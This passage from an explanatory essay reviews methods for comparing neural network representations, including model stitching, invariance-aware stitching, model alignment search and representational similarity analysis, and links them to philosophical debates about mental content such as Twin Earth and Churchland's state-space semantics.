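Two further tests compared direct matching with the accuracy of linear probes. The first removed more and more directions from a layer's representation and checked whether the similarity score fell in step with a probe's accuracy. For direct matching judged by accuracy, the rank correlation (1 if the two orders agree perfectly) was between 0.86 and 0.92 across three datasets and both architectures, compared with 0.63 to 0.90 for CKA. The second test compared all the layers of networks with different starting weights, and on ImageNet the correlation for direct matching was 0.96 for ResNets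 and 0.92 for transformers. These are good results, but both tests measure a representation only by how well a probe can name the class from it. Representations based on shape and on colour can do equally well on that measure, so neither test could show whether direct matching distinguishes them.

Direct matching works poorly on transformers. Between different transformers, direct matching judged by accuracy found the corresponding layer 11.85% of the time, barely better than guessing. CKA found it only 34.81% of the time, so the difficulty is not limited to stitching. On ImageNet, direct matching gave very low similarity even between the later layers of a single transformer. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that the task may be too hard for such a small model, leaving it with brittle representations, or that its late representations vary in so few directions that matching makes them collapse.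 They leave the question open and note that they tested only image classifiers.

Athanasiadis and colleagues consider direct matching too harsh in one respect, because it penalises every discrepancy, even in directions that the receiver's later layers don't use. Hernandez and colleagues had met the same problem when their directly matched stitches did not reach high task accuracy even after 30 passes through the data, compared with four for ordinary stitches. They supposed that the matched stitches had no way to learn which directions mattered.

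Direct matching is also too lenient, because the receiver's representations cluster by class in late layers. Suppose the sender records only the class. The directly matched stitch then maps each class to the average of the receiver's representations for that class, which minimises the squared error. This error is large in early layers, where representations of the same class differ greatly, and smaller in late layers, where they lie close together. If only 5% of the receiver's variation in a late layer is within classes, the stitch can reproduce the other 95% from the class alone. This would account for Athanasiadis and colleagues' finding that direct matching, like the other objectives, gave high similarity in deep layers between a network that relied on coloured pixels and one that did not.

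### What a failed stitch means

Although success is weak evidence of similarity, Balogh and Jelasity think that failure under task-loss matching can be evidence that two representations are not functionally similar. An experimenter first has to rule out a badly trained stitch. Smith and colleagues at first could not stitch untrained senders into a small network, but some of these senders worked when they tried other random seeds. Csiszárik and colleagues had found that the stitch's starting point affects the result, so later experimenters often start from the direct-matching solution, as both Balogh and Jelasity and Athanasiadis and colleagues did.

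Stitching the receiver into itself tests whether training can find a good stitch. A stitch that changes nothing would succeed, so if training finds only bad ones, the cause is the training or a penalty on the weights. Direct matching with a linear map doesn't depend on this search, because a formula gives the closest fit, though the network may still classify badly with that map.

A well-trained stitch can also fail because the permitted map is too weak. In the earlier example with two coins, no linear map could compute whether exactly one toss was heads, even from a representation that stored both results. To test whether the map is too weak or the sender lacks the information the task requires, an experimenter can train a larger, non-linear classifier on the sender's frozen representation. If the classifier succeeds, the representation contains the information. If it fails, the information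 may be missing, or the classifier may have been badly trained or still too weak.

The last column of Balogh and Jelasity's self-stitching results includes a case of low accuracy that missing information cannot explain. When layer 1 fed the part of the network that follows layer 8, relative accuracy was 0.40, or about 37% of pictures correct. Layer 8 gets all its information about the picture from layer 1, so layer 1 must hold at least as much. The stitch could not do the work of the seven blocks it replaced. In the other direction, from layer 8 into layer 1, the stitched network lost no accuracy, although those seven blocks may have discarded most of the information about the picture.

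## Tests that demand more than task success

A sender that relies on colour can work with a receiver that relies on shape as long as colour and shape always match in the pictures used for the stitch. Stricter tests break this match, either with pictures that the sender treats as the same but the receiver may not, or with pictures in which an experimenter has varied colour and shape separately. Another test swaps part of a representation between networks and checks whether behaviour changes as expected.

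### Pictures that the sender cannot tell apart

Every network ignores some differences between its inputs. For example, a bird classifier that uses only shape may represent a Black-capped Chickadee the same way if its cap is recoloured orange. Researchers usually use human judgement to decide which differences a network should ignore. In *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022) instead used another network as the standard. They generated pairs of inputs that this reference network represents almost identically (called identically represented inputs), then measured how similarly a second network represented the inputs in each pair.

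Athanasiadis and colleagues brought these inputs into stitching in a paper for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. For each training photograph x, they start with a picture x′ of random noise and run both through the sender's first layers, f. They then adjust the pixels of x′ in 200 small steps to reduce the relative difference

‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖.

An exact match is hard to reach, so a small remaining difference is allowed. The finished x′ has to reproduce whatever the sender's first layers retain from the photograph, but the features those layers ignore can remain noise, so x′ need not look like the photograph.

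Next they train the stitch s on the generated pictures, using the receiver's own behaviour as the target. If the aim is to match outputs, training tries to achieve

g₂(s(f(x′))) ≈ g₂(g₁(x′)),

where g₁ and g₂ are the receiver's first and last layers. Since f(x′) is almost the same as f(x), the left side is also roughly what the stitched network outputs for the original photograph. Training therefore pushes the stitched network to give the photograph the answer that the receiver gives the generated picture. If the receiver treats the two as alike, this is also its answer for the photograph, and the stitch will work on ordinary test photographs. If it doesn't, the stitch learns wrong answers, and agreement with the receiver drops.

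Suppose the sender records only background colour and the receiver uses only the shape of the digit. Given a red picture of a 0, the procedure might produce random marks on a red background. The receiver would output whichever digit the marks resembled, perhaps a 4 for one red picture and an 8 for the next. Red would no longer predict the receiver's answer, so the stitch could not learn to turn red into "0".

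Training the stitch on true labels would not reveal this problem. Since x′ has the same label as x and the sender represents the two alike, the stitch would learn much the same thing as in ordinary stitching. The receiver's differences from the sender matter only if the receiver's own first layers process the generated picture.

### An example with one variable

Athanasiadis and colleagues illustrate the method with two functions, f and g, and a linear stitch trained to turn f's output into g's. The stitch appears to align the two perfectly on the inputs available for training. But when training also includes other inputs that f maps to the same outputs, the best stitch no longer matches g, even on the original inputs.

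The functions f(x) = |x| and g(x) = x behave in this way. If the available inputs are 1, 2 and 3, both functions output 1, 2 and 3, and a stitch that changes nothing has no error. But for the inputs −1, −2 and −3, f again outputs 1, 2 and 3, while g outputs −1, −2 and −3. With all six inputs in the training set, the stitch receives each of the values 1, 2 and 3 twice, once with the same value as the target and once with its negative. To minimise the squared error, it has to output 0 every time. Its mean squared error on the original three inputs is then (1 + 4 + 9)/3, or about 4.7.

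The ordinary stitch gives the correct result for positive numbers, and someone who never uses negative numbers loses nothing by using f in place of g. The stricter test measures whether the two functions would remain interchangeable if the inputs changed in ways that don't affect f's output.

### Results for networks with different cues

Because accuracy ignores differences in confidence, Athanasiadis and colleagues compare the full lists of probabilities instead. If the receiver alone gives the probabilities p and the stitched network gives q, the agreement for that picture is

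p · q / max(p · p, q · q).

Identical lists of probabilities score 1. If the receiver gives two species probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the stitched network gives them 0.6 and 0.4, both rank the same species first, but agreement is only 0.58/0.82, or about 0.71.

They stitched four kinds of sender into one receiver, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10: the receiver itself, a network that differed from it only in its random starting weights, a network that had learned its features by self-supervision, and a network that relied on the added pixels described earlier. Under ordinary stitching, this last sender had agreed closely with the receiver at deep cuts. When they trained the stitch on identically represented inputs, its agreement soon fell to chance as the cut moved deeper. Agreement also declined more sharply with depth for each successive sender in the list.

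To check whether the generated pictures were bad training material, Athanasiadis and colleagues trained stitches on the same pictures with the true labels as targets. The results resembled those of ordinary stitching, so the pictures still conveyed the right class to the sender. The researchers also gave original photographs to one copy of a network and the generated versions to another. When they stitched the two copies together using direct matching, the fit was close to perfect.

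This test comes closer to the hospital's concern than ordinary stitching does. The sender passes only if its representation retains whatever determines the receiver's answers, even on pictures unlike the original data. A sender that has discarded shape will fail with a shape-based receiver, even though shape and colour carry the same information in Shannon's sense if they always match.

But the sender may retain a cue without relying on it. Suppose a colour-based network still carries the digit's shape at an early layer. Pictures generated from that layer will preserve both shape and colour, so a shape-based receiver can recognise them and the pair may pass the test. Cutting the sender at a later layer might reveal a difference, if that layer has discarded shape. Reversing the roles also helps, because a shape-based sender that discards colour will fail with a colour-based receiver, whatever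 the colour-based network's early layers retain.

A low score is harder to interpret. Networks that differed only in their starting weights also agreed less under the stricter test, even though their training had not given them different cues. They may use much the same features in real photographs and still respond differently to images generated from noise.

Whether a stitch works is independent of whether the networks ignore the same things. In the earlier example of two coin tosses, the two representations distinguish the same cases, but no linear stitch can convert the one that stores both results into the one that stores whether the results differ. Athanasiadis and colleagues therefore test both requirements.

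### Cues that neither network had seen

Smith and colleagues had shown that a stitch can use a cue that the receiver never learned. Athanasiadis and colleagues measured this tendency in the experiment described earlier, where they joined an ImageNet sender to a CIFAR-10 receiver using photographs with pixels that were in neither network's training data. Their measure, excessive agreement, is the stitched network's agreement with the receiver on photographs with the usual pixels minus its agreement after the pixels are swapped between classes. If agreement is 85% with the usual pixels and 50% with swapped ones, the excess is 35 percentage points.

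Ordinary stitches had an excess with every training objective, though it was smallest when the pixels were uninformative random noise. Training on identically represented inputs sharply reduced the excess, often to nearly zero.

The likely reason is that the pixel stops predicting the target. When an ordinary photograph of a cat contains a cat pixel, the receiver classifies it as a cat, so the stitch can learn to turn the pixel into the receiver's answer. The generated version may keep the pixel but lose details of the cat that the receiver needs. The receiver's answer then varies, and the pixel predicts it poorly. Stitches trained on generated pictures with the true labels support this explanation, because the pixel still predicted those labels and the stitches kept using it.

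### Robust and ordinary networks

An adversarial example is a picture altered slightly to make a network misclassify it. Including such pictures in a network's training can make it more robust. Balogh and Jelasity (2023), in *On the Functional Similarity of Robust and Non-Robust Neural Representations*, describe robust image classifiers, unlike ordinary ones, as invertible, which means that one can recover a picture from its representation. Yet when they stitched robust and ordinary networks together using true labels, the two kinds appeared functionally similar.

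Athanasiadis and colleagues tried every combination of robust and ordinary networks as sender and receiver. Their robust networks had been trained on equal numbers of unaltered and altered CIFAR-10 photographs. The alterations changed each colour value by at most 8 steps on a 255-step scale. They trained and tested the stitches separately on unaltered and altered photographs.

Robust and ordinary networks again looked similar when the stitch used ordinary photographs and there was no requirement about what the networks ignore. The stitched network's answers mostly changed smoothly from the receiver's to the sender's as the cut moved deeper. The exceptions came from matching only the receiver's outputs on altered photographs, which failed when the receiver was an ordinary network. Tests with identically represented inputs showed differences in every combination of networks, but pairs of robust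 networks consistently agreed more than other pairs. Two other architectures and a larger set of photographs gave similar results.

Pictures generated from a robust sender probably stay closer to the original photographs, because its representation preserves more of their visible content. Another robust network can recognise these pictures and is less likely to be misled by the small remaining differences. An ordinary sender may classify a pattern as a cat even though no other network would.

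The finding supports an earlier claim by Jones and colleagues that robust networks converge on a shared structure. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) questions their evidence, partly because they compared representations instead of predictions and used CKA, which has known pitfalls. Athanasiadis and colleagues' method, invariance-aware stitching, avoids both objections because it scores the stitched network's predictions. But it shows only that robust networks are more alike than ordinary ones, and robust networks that had learned the same shortcut might also agree.

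### Matching the receiver's later layers

Invariance-aware stitching still needs a rule for what the stitch should match. Athanasiadis and colleagues propose functional latent alignment as a compromise between matching only the receiver's outputs, which may be too lenient, and the direct matching that Balogh and Jelasity recommend, which can be too strict. Their method compares the stitched network's values with those of the receiver running alone, both at the stitch and at later layers up to the one before the classifier. At each layer, it divides the size of the discrepancy by the size of the receiver's values, then averages the results.

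In the earlier example, the stitch can pass on either background brightness (variance 100) or bill length (variance 1), and the receiver's later layers use only bill length. Suppose the method compares the networks at the stitch and at three later layers. The relative discrepancies are roughly as follows.

| What the stitch keeps | At the stitch | At each later layer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
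| Brightness | 0.1 | 1 | 0.78 |
| Bill length | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |

Direct matching would keep brightness, but functional latent alignment keeps bill length because that reproduces the receiver's later processing.

No objective was best for every architecture in the experiments. For the convolutional networks, functional latent alignment resisted unseen cues about as well as direct matching and generally gave higher agreement. For a small vision transformer, direct matching resisted the cues better than functional latent alignment. Matching the outputs generally gave the highest agreement for transformers, but stitches trained this way also made more use of the added pixels. Athanasiadis and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between finding a useful alignment and avoiding cues that neither network had learned. The objective with the highest score may therefore be the one that exploits the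 most cues.

Training the stitch can also fail. On ImageNet-100, a dataset with 100 classes, training by matching outputs did not produce a good stitch from a larger vision transformer to itself, even though a stitch that changed nothing would have worked perfectly. A low score from that set-up is therefore weak evidence about similarity.

Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that no independent measure of true functional similarity exists to check their scores against. They judged the methods by whether the results matched reasonable expectations. This test is fairly convincing for the network trained with added pixels, because they knew which cue it had learned. It is weaker evidence that the method correctly ranks a self-supervised network against one with different starting weights, since nobody knows which of the two is closer to the receiver.

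All the experiments used image classifiers, and most used small photographs in ten classes. The method also takes a lot of computation. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photographs, so testing one ResNet-18 sender at nine cuts requires generating 450,000 pictures, each with 200 rounds of adjustment.

### Pictures in which the cues vary separately

An experimenter who already suspects a particular cue can use an easier test. Suppose one classifier names digits by shape, and another names them by background colour, answering with the digit that usually appears on that colour. If both read their own cue perfectly, they always agree on pictures where every digit has its usual colour. But if each picture is given one of ten equally likely shapes and, independently, one of ten equally likely colours, they agree on only about 10% of pictures, because the colour matches the shape only by chance.

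The same test can measure partial reliance. Suppose a third classifier follows colour on 40% of pictures and shape on the other 60%, whether or not colour and shape match. When the two cues vary independently, it agrees with the shape classifier on all of the 60% and on a tenth of the 40%, for a total of 64% of pictures.

| Test pictures | Shape and colour classifiers agree | Shape and mixed classifiers agree |
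|---|---|---|
| Colour always matches shape | 100% | 100% |
| Colour independent of shape | 10% | 64% |
| Colour never matches shape | 0% | 60% |

A few pictures are enough to expose a complete difference in cues, because the chance that the shape and colour classifiers agree on three independent pictures in a row is 0.1³, or one in a thousand. Pictures with matching cues would not reveal the difference, even if there were a million of them.

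In a stitching experiment, separating the cues only in the test pictures tests something different from separating them in the training pictures too. Suppose an experimenter trains a stitch from a colour-based sender to a shape-based receiver on pictures whose colour and shape cues match, then tests the stitched network on pictures where the cues are independent. If it agrees with the receiver only 10% of the time, this particular stitch passes on colour. If agreement stays near 100%, the sender's representation must contain shape information that the stitch passes on. Athanasiadis and colleagues use swapped pixels for a test of this kind.

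She could then train a new stitch on pictures with independent cues, using shape as the label. If the sender's representation contained only colour, every stitch would score about 10%, however well trained. If the new stitch reaches 90%, the representation contains shape in a form the stitch can use, even if the sender's own answers don't depend on it. Smith and colleagues' coloured digits suit both experiments because one of their datasets already gives each digit a random background.

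In the hospital example, the equivalent test is to move metal tokens between scans of healthy and sick patients. If this changes the new network's answers but not the old one's, the networks differ in their use of a cue that matters, however well each works with the other's layers. This directly tests whether two systems rely on the same cue, but someone has to think of the cue first. Using identically represented inputs doesn't require choosing cues in advance, because the procedure lets anything the sender ignores vary, but the resulting images may be unlike any real scan.

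### Swapping part of a representation

A stitch replaces the receiver's entire representation, so it can succeed by supplying one acceptable set of values for each answer. *Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) introduced a test that replaces only part of the representation. The method searches for a part of each network's representation that controls behaviour and the networks can exchange in both directions.

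Most of the experiments used small networks that read symbols one at a time. In the main task, a network reads between 1 and 20 symbols that stand for objects, followed by a trigger symbol. It then has to output one response symbol for each object and stop. Grant trained the networks to more than 99.99% accuracy and froze them before comparing them.

Let h_A be the list of internal values in network A at some point in a sequence, and h_B the list in network B. The method gives each network its own map, Q_A or Q_B, which can rotate or reflect the values and rescale them all by one number. To transfer information from A to B, it takes these steps:

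1. Compute Q_A h_A and Q_B h_B.
2. Replace the first k values of Q_B h_B with the first k values of Q_A h_A.
3. Apply the inverse of Q_B to return the mixed list to B's usual form.
4. Let B continue from there.

If A has read seven objects and B has read three, B should now produce seven responses. Grant trains the maps to produce this behaviour when information moves from A to B, from B to A, and between different sequences within each network. The swaps within a network encourage the first k values to contain what matters for behaviour and leave the rest outside. The score is the network's accuracy on swaps not used in training, in whichever direction does worst. If k covers the whole representation, the swap replaces all of B's values, and the method becomes a form of stitching with a reversible map.

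For recurrent networks, which carry a state from one symbol to the next, k could be as low as 4. Ordinary stitching was nearly perfect even when the stitch could pass on only two independent directions. Grant explains that a stitch needs to produce only one sufficient state for each behaviour. The stitch can also use directions that the sender ignores, whereas a well-trained swap excludes them.

Swaps worked well between recurrent networks that differed only in their starting weights. Swaps of internal states between recurrent networks and transformers worked badly, even though CKA suggested some similarity. Earlier work had found that the transformers recompute the count from the preceding symbols at each step. Changing one stored state would therefore not change the rest of the sequence as it would in a recurrent network.

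Grant then compared recurrent networks trained on different counting tasks. One task required the number of objects modulo 4, so five objects required one response. Another required the number rounded to the nearest multiple of 3. Swaps within each of these networks could successfully change a single numerical variable. Swaps between these networks and ones trained on the original counting task worked less well, and Grant concludes that the networks encode number differently for different tasks. The networks might also differ in content, because a network that computes only the remainder doesn't have to store whether there were five objects or nine. The restricted maps could also have made the swaps less successful, since two networks might store the same number in forms that no rotation could align.

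In a further experiment, Grant trained some copies of a small language model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, to produce toxic text and others nontoxic text. Models predicted the right words more often after swaps between two toxic models than after swaps between a toxic and a nontoxic one. However, nontoxic models did not match one another significantly better than they matched toxic ones. A developer might use the method to check a new model against a known toxic one, but this asymmetry limits what they could conclude from a low score.

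Grant also considers systems that an experimenter can record but not alter, such as most brains. Training cannot include swaps into such a system, so the method instead pushes each mixed list towards a recorded state that goes with the desired behaviour. In a simulation with two artificial networks, this worked better than stitching for the swaps that could not be tested during training. Confirming the result in a real brain would still require a way to stimulate it.

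A successful swap is evidence that two networks use a shared part of their representations in the same way. This is stronger evidence than a probe recovering the information, because the networks' behaviour has to change when the information changes. But Grant's method does not guarantee that a swap moves only relevant information, and most of the tasks tested so far are very simple.

A successful swap also doesn't show how each network arrived at the information. Suppose one diagnostic network detects pneumonia from the lungs and another infers it from the metal token, and both store the diagnosis in a few values that their last layers read. Copying those values from the token-based network into the lung-based one would change the diagnosis as expected. Testing on scans with swapped tokens would expose the difference only if the experimenter compared the networks' answers with the patients'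 true condition, rather than with the source network's answer.

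## The same question in the philosophy of mind

The stored diagnoses in the lung-based and token-based networks may not mean the same thing, even if an experimenter can swap them. This is a question about content, the philosophers' term for what a representation is about. The belief that chickadees are small, for example, is about chickadees and is true only if they are small. Philosophers have long disagreed about what gives a mental state its content, and one of their answers closely resembles the claim that representations used in the same way carry the same information.

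### Same role, same content

Functional role semantics, also called conceptual role semantics, is the view that a mental state has its content because of what causes it, how it interacts with other states, and what it leads the thinker to infer and do. Block (1986) presents it as a variant of functionalism, the view that a state is a belief or a pain because of its causal role rather than what it is made of. Roughly, a thought is about rain because wet windows tend to cause it, it leads to the thought that the washing will get wet, and someone who has it and wants to stay dry will pick up an umbrella.

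The argument from same role to same content can take this form:

1. We attribute contents to thoughts in order to explain what people infer and do.
2. Two thoughts with the same role lead to the same inferences and actions in every circumstance.
3. So no explanation of behaviour requires us to give them different contents.
4. Content has no other job.
5. So thoughts with the same role have the same content.

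The first step is common sense, and the second is true by definition, because a role covers everything a thought would do in any circumstance. Having the same role is therefore much more demanding than the functional similarity that researchers measure in networks. The shape system and the plumage system may agree on every test picture, but they would give different answers for an Ovenbird, so their states don't have the same role. A role theorist can therefore accept the argument and still deny that a successful stitch shows that two states have the same content.

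The standard may even be too demanding for any two thinkers to meet. If a thought's content depends on all its connections to other thoughts, what someone means by "dog" depends on what she thinks about lightbulbs. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore, the best-known critics of this view, call it semantic holism and argue that it would make communication, language learning and scientific progress impossible. It would still be true that thoughts with the same role have the same content, but no two real people would have thoughts with the same role. A role theorist can avoid this by counting only some of the connections, but then has to explain which ones and why.

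The fourth step is the most disputed. Shea (2003), in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, agrees that we explain behaviour by attributing contents, but also says that a thought's content specifies how its truth depends on the world. If content does both, two thoughts could have the same effects on behaviour and still differ in what would make them true.

### Twin Earth

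Hilary Putnam's "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975) contains the most famous example of such a difference. Putnam imagines a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like Earth except that the liquid its people call "water" is not H₂O but another compound, XYZ. It looks and tastes like water, quenches thirst and fills the lakes. In 1750, before chemists on either planet could have told the liquids apart, a man on Earth has an exact duplicate on Twin Earth, with the same feelings and the same words running through his head. (Human bodies contain water, so the two could not be exact duplicates, but most philosophers treat this as an accident of the example.)

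Putnam judged that the first man's word "water" refers to H₂O and the second man's refers to XYZ, though neither could explain the difference. If the first man travelled to Twin Earth, pointed at a lake and called it water, he would be wrong. Putnam's conclusion was about the meanings of words, and later philosophers extended it to thoughts. If a role consists only of what happens between a person's senses and muscles, the two men's thoughts have the same role but different truth conditions.

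One reply, from Gilbert Harman, is that a thought's role should include things outside the thinker, so that drinking H₂O is part of the role of one man's thoughts and drinking XYZ is part of the role of the other's. The roles then differ, and Twin Earth is no longer a counterexample. But this also means that nobody could establish that the two men's thoughts have the same role by examining the men alone.

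Another reply divides content in two. Narrow content is whatever the duplicates share, while broad content also depends on their surroundings and includes what they refer to. The role theorist can then claim that having the same internal role guarantees only the same narrow content. Brook and Stainton, in *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation*, give two reasons to find narrow content plausible. The contents of our thoughts seem to stay with us whatever environment we are in, and we seem to be aware of many of them in a way that would be odd if they depended on unseen facts about chemistry. It is harder to imagine not knowing what one is thinking than not knowing what a word means, which happens often.

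Narrow content is hard to specify. The duplicates' shared content cannot be that water is wet, because only one of them is thinking about water. "The clear liquid in lakes is wet" has a similar problem, since "lakes" refers to different lakes on each planet.

Networks can have twins too. Suppose an engineer copies the shape system, weight for weight, and installs the copy on a planet where an unrelated species looks exactly like the Black-capped Chickadee. The two networks are interchangeable at every layer, and any geometric comparison on the same photographs will give a perfect score. But in normal use, a state that carries information about chickadees here carries information about the other species there. No comparison of the networks' activations alone could detect this difference. Mutual information accounts for it, because mutual information depends on which birds each network encounters.

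### The inverted spectrum

The inverted spectrum, a different kind of challenge, dates back to the seventeenth century, when John Locke suggested that a violet might produce in one man's mind the idea that a marigold produces in another's, without either ever finding out. In the usual modern version, a woman has had red and green experiences swapped since birth. She has learned to call tomatoes "red" and to stop at red lights, so she behaves like everyone else. If her experience of a tomato still differs from other people's, then experiences that play the same role can be different.

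Some role theorists deny that the swap would be undetectable, because human colour experience is not symmetrical. A dark enough yellow looks brown, which most people count as a separate colour, but a dark blue still looks blue. Someone with yellow and blue swapped would experience navy cloth as others experience brown, and might be surprised that people call it a shade of blue. Her judgements about which colours are similar could reveal the swap. The reply is good for human beings, but a defender of the example can imagine creatures whose colour experiences are perfectly symmetrical.

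A role theorist can also grant that the swap is possible but deny that it affects content. The woman and her neighbours each have an experience that is normally caused by ripe tomatoes, leads to the belief that the tomato is red, and is accurate only if the tomato is red. On this view, their experiences differ in what they are like but not in what they are about. The inverted spectrum would then count against functionalism about experience but not against role semantics. Philosophers who think that what an experience is like is part of its content will reject this reply.

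Geometric comparisons could not detect a perfectly symmetrical inversion either, since a reflection of the space of colours leaves every distance unchanged.

### Churchland's state-space semantics

Paul Churchland applied a similar idea to neural networks. If a layer has three units, its activations for any input are a point in a three-dimensional space, and Churchland proposed that the point's position determines its content. According to *Representation in Neural Networks* (Townsend, 2023), each axis in his early examples stood for a property of the input. In a space for colours, each axis might stand for a range of wavelengths. Two representations had the same content if they occupied the same position.

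Fodor and Lepore replied to Churchland in 1992 that two positions can be the same only if their spaces are the same, and two spaces are the same only if their axes mean the same things. Churchland's explanation of when two representations have the same meaning therefore assumed that we already know when two axes do. Requiring identical spaces is also a practical problem, because one network may have 80 units in a layer and another 256. No two brains have the same neurons with the same connections, yet people can presumably share a thought.

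In 1998 Churchland stopped relying on meaningful axes. In a passage that Shea quotes, Churchland says that a point's content depends on its position relative to all the other contentful points in the space and on its causal relations to stable features of the external environment. Relative position is a kind of internal role. The causal relations might allow Churchland to distinguish the thoughts of Putnam's duplicates, but his defence against Fodor and Lepore relied on relative position.

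### Comparing distances between networks

Churchland took his defence from an experiment by Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell. In *How Can I Know What You Think?* (1998), they proposed that points in two spaces represent the same thing if each has the same distances from the other points in its own space. To compare two networks, they ran the same inputs through both, measured the distance between every pair of points in each network's hidden layer, and correlated the two lists of distances. This method works for networks with different numbers of units and doesn't require knowing what any unit means.

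Laakso and Cottrell tried this on small networks that learned to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Each list therefore contains 196,251 distances, one for each pair of samples. The networks received the samples in four different forms, which they compare to the senses of different species. The "real" form gave measurements of the light at 12 wavelengths as decimals. A second form gave the same measurements in binary digits, and a third, the Gaussian form, spread each measurement over five units. The "sequential" form gave only the sample's three-digit serial number, which was of some use because the samples were filed by colour.

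In the first experiment, every network had three hidden units. In the second, the researchers varied the number of hidden units and used only the real and sequential forms. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn the task, so the results below exclude them.

| Comparison | Correlation between distances |
|---|---|
| Same form of input, different starting weights | Above 0.87 |
| Real, binary and Gaussian networks with one another | Above 0.8 |
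| Same form of input, 3 to 10 hidden units | 0.93 on average |
| Real network's hidden layer with its own input | 0.23 on average |
| Real with sequential networks, second experiment | About 0.3 |

Laakso and Cottrell call their measure "a robust criterion of content similarity", of just the sort that Fodor and Lepore had demanded. They accept that we may not be able to compare experiences, but think we can compare neural representations. They published a longer version of their paper in 2000, and Townsend later repeated its experiments with similar results.

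The results show that networks with different weights and different numbers of units can develop similar geometry. The evidence that networks with different senses can do so is weaker, because most of the input forms were alike. The real and Gaussian forms had almost identical geometry before any learning (a correlation of nearly 1), and the binary form correlated with both at about 0.6. Only the sequential networks had very different senses, and in the second experiment their geometry had little in common with that of the real networks, although both had learned the same five colour names. Laakso and Cottrell attribute the low similarity to shorter training.

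A high correlation can also hide large differences between networks. Townsend trained networks to recognise ten people from eight photographs each. Among networks with 5 to 25 hidden units, the average correlation over all the points was 0.83. But when Townsend averaged each person's points and compared only the distances between those averages, the correlation was 0.07, so the networks differed almost completely in which people they placed close together. Such differences are not inevitable, since in networks with 80 hidden units the two figures were 0.94 and 0.81.

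The smaller networks could score 0.83 simply because they both keep each person's photographs together, the same kind of clustering that helps stitches succeed. Ten people with eight photographs each give 3,160 pairs of photographs, of which 280 show the same person twice. If the distance is close to zero for these 280 pairs and averages 1 for the rest, with random variation of about 0.13 that is unrelated between the two networks, this clustering alone produces a correlation of about 0.84.

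### What a shared position leaves out

In 1999, Fodor and Lepore argued that Churchland's reply missed the point. They doubted that comparing spaces with different numbers of dimensions would measure similarity of meaning, though they had never doubted that someone could devise a way to compare them. *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis*, a supplement to a paper by Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, gives two of Fodor and Lepore's examples.

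In the first example, the two spaces have different dimensions. Suppose one person's concept of a dog includes a dimension for loyalty and another's does not. How similar the two concepts are depends on how much weight loyalty has, and Fodor and Lepore see no principled way to set that weight. In the second example, the positions match but the dimensions differ. One person represents dogs as small in size and medium in speed, while another represents them as small in usefulness and medium in furriness. The numbers may be identical, but the two people think of dogs differently.

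Fodor and Lepore also argue that contents cannot be similar unless they could be identical, and that Churchland had no account of identity. Shea agrees with the first point but not the second. On Laakso and Cottrell's measure, contents would be identical if the distances matched perfectly. That would happen if two copies of a network had the same starting weights and saw the same samples in the same order. This almost never happens in practice, but an account of identity can be coherent even if few real cases satisfy it. This answers the charge of incoherence well, but it doesn't help with the example of the dogs, where the match is perfect and the contents still differ.

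In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, a 2022 preprint revised in 2023, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues built networks that resemble the two people in that example. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) is a later development of Laakso and Cottrell's method, and neuroscientists use it widely to compare brains with artificial networks. The researchers trained one network on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs and others on copies in which the position of a single added pixel revealed the class. The ordinary network ignored the pixel, whereas the others could classify perfectly with it but did little better than chance without it.

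The researchers then chose the added pixels' positions carefully. If the ordinary network represented cats and dogs as similar, they put the cat pixel near the dog pixel. On pictures with the added pixels, a network trained this way matched the ordinary network's geometry about as well as a second ordinary network did. The match was much worse when the pixels' positions were unrelated to the ordinary network's geometry. It was also poor for every pixel-based network when the test pictures lacked the added pixels.

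Dujmović and colleagues applied the same method to recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, a region involved in recognising objects. They added small patches to the pictures the animals had seen, placing them to mimic the geometry of the recordings. A network that relied entirely on the patches matched that geometry as well as a network trained on ordinary photographs did.

In a final study, the researchers tested whether such a coincidence could occur without an experimenter arranging it, so they positioned the pixels without looking at any brain's geometry. They put related categories close together, with living things towards the bottom of the picture, objects towards the top, and human and animal faces in related positions. The resulting network matched recordings from human inferior temporal cortex as well as an ordinary network did, and better than a network with randomly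 placed pixels. Shape, colour and texture may all be more alike in related categories, so any of them could produce a similar match. The researchers acknowledge that they have not shown that this explains any particular published result.

Whether two systems with similar geometry also have similar contents depends on one's theory of content. If content depends on relations to things in the world, a network that responds to a pixel and a brain that responds to an animal's appearance can have the same geometry but different contents. If content consists entirely of relations among a system's own states, the two have similar contents by definition. Dujmović and colleagues point out that anyone who accepts this second view must still explain why the similarity disappears when the pixels are removed. Churchland's requirement of causal relations to the environment could in principle distinguish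 the two systems, but a correlation between distances does not test whether that requirement is met.

A low score is not decisive either, since distances can change while the information stays the same. Shea similarly points out that two networks may have groups of points with the same contents but arrange those groups differently. He therefore regards Laakso and Cottrell's test as a very strong sufficient condition for sameness of content, provided that the networks learned to give the same outputs for the same samples, but not as a necessary one.

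### Content from use and from the world

In Shea's own theory, geometry identifies the states that have content but does not determine what they represent. A trained network's representations usually form clusters, and each cluster counts as one state. What a cluster represents depends on the inputs that produce it, the outputs it leads to and the circumstances in which it developed. If pictures of chickadees produce a cluster, and training formed it because it led to the answer "chickadee", then it represents chickadees, wherever it lies relative to the cluster for thrushes.

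Shea's later book, *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), generalises this combination of use and relation to the world. A system needs a task, which is roughly an outcome that it produces reliably in varied circumstances and that learning, evolution or a similar process has stabilised. An internal state's content is the condition in the world whose connection with that state most directly explains how the system succeeds at its task. That connection may be a correlation or, for several states together, a shared structure. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2019) cite the book for a related requirement in neuroscience. They write that calling neural activity a representation implies that later neurons use its information in a way that contributes to behaviour, which an experimenter can test by altering the activity.

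The shape system and the plumage system have the same task because both were trained to name species correctly. Suppose each has a late state that leads to the answer "Black-capped Chickadee". These states plausibly have the same content, because the most direct explanation of a right answer in either system is that the state occurs when the bird is a chickadee.

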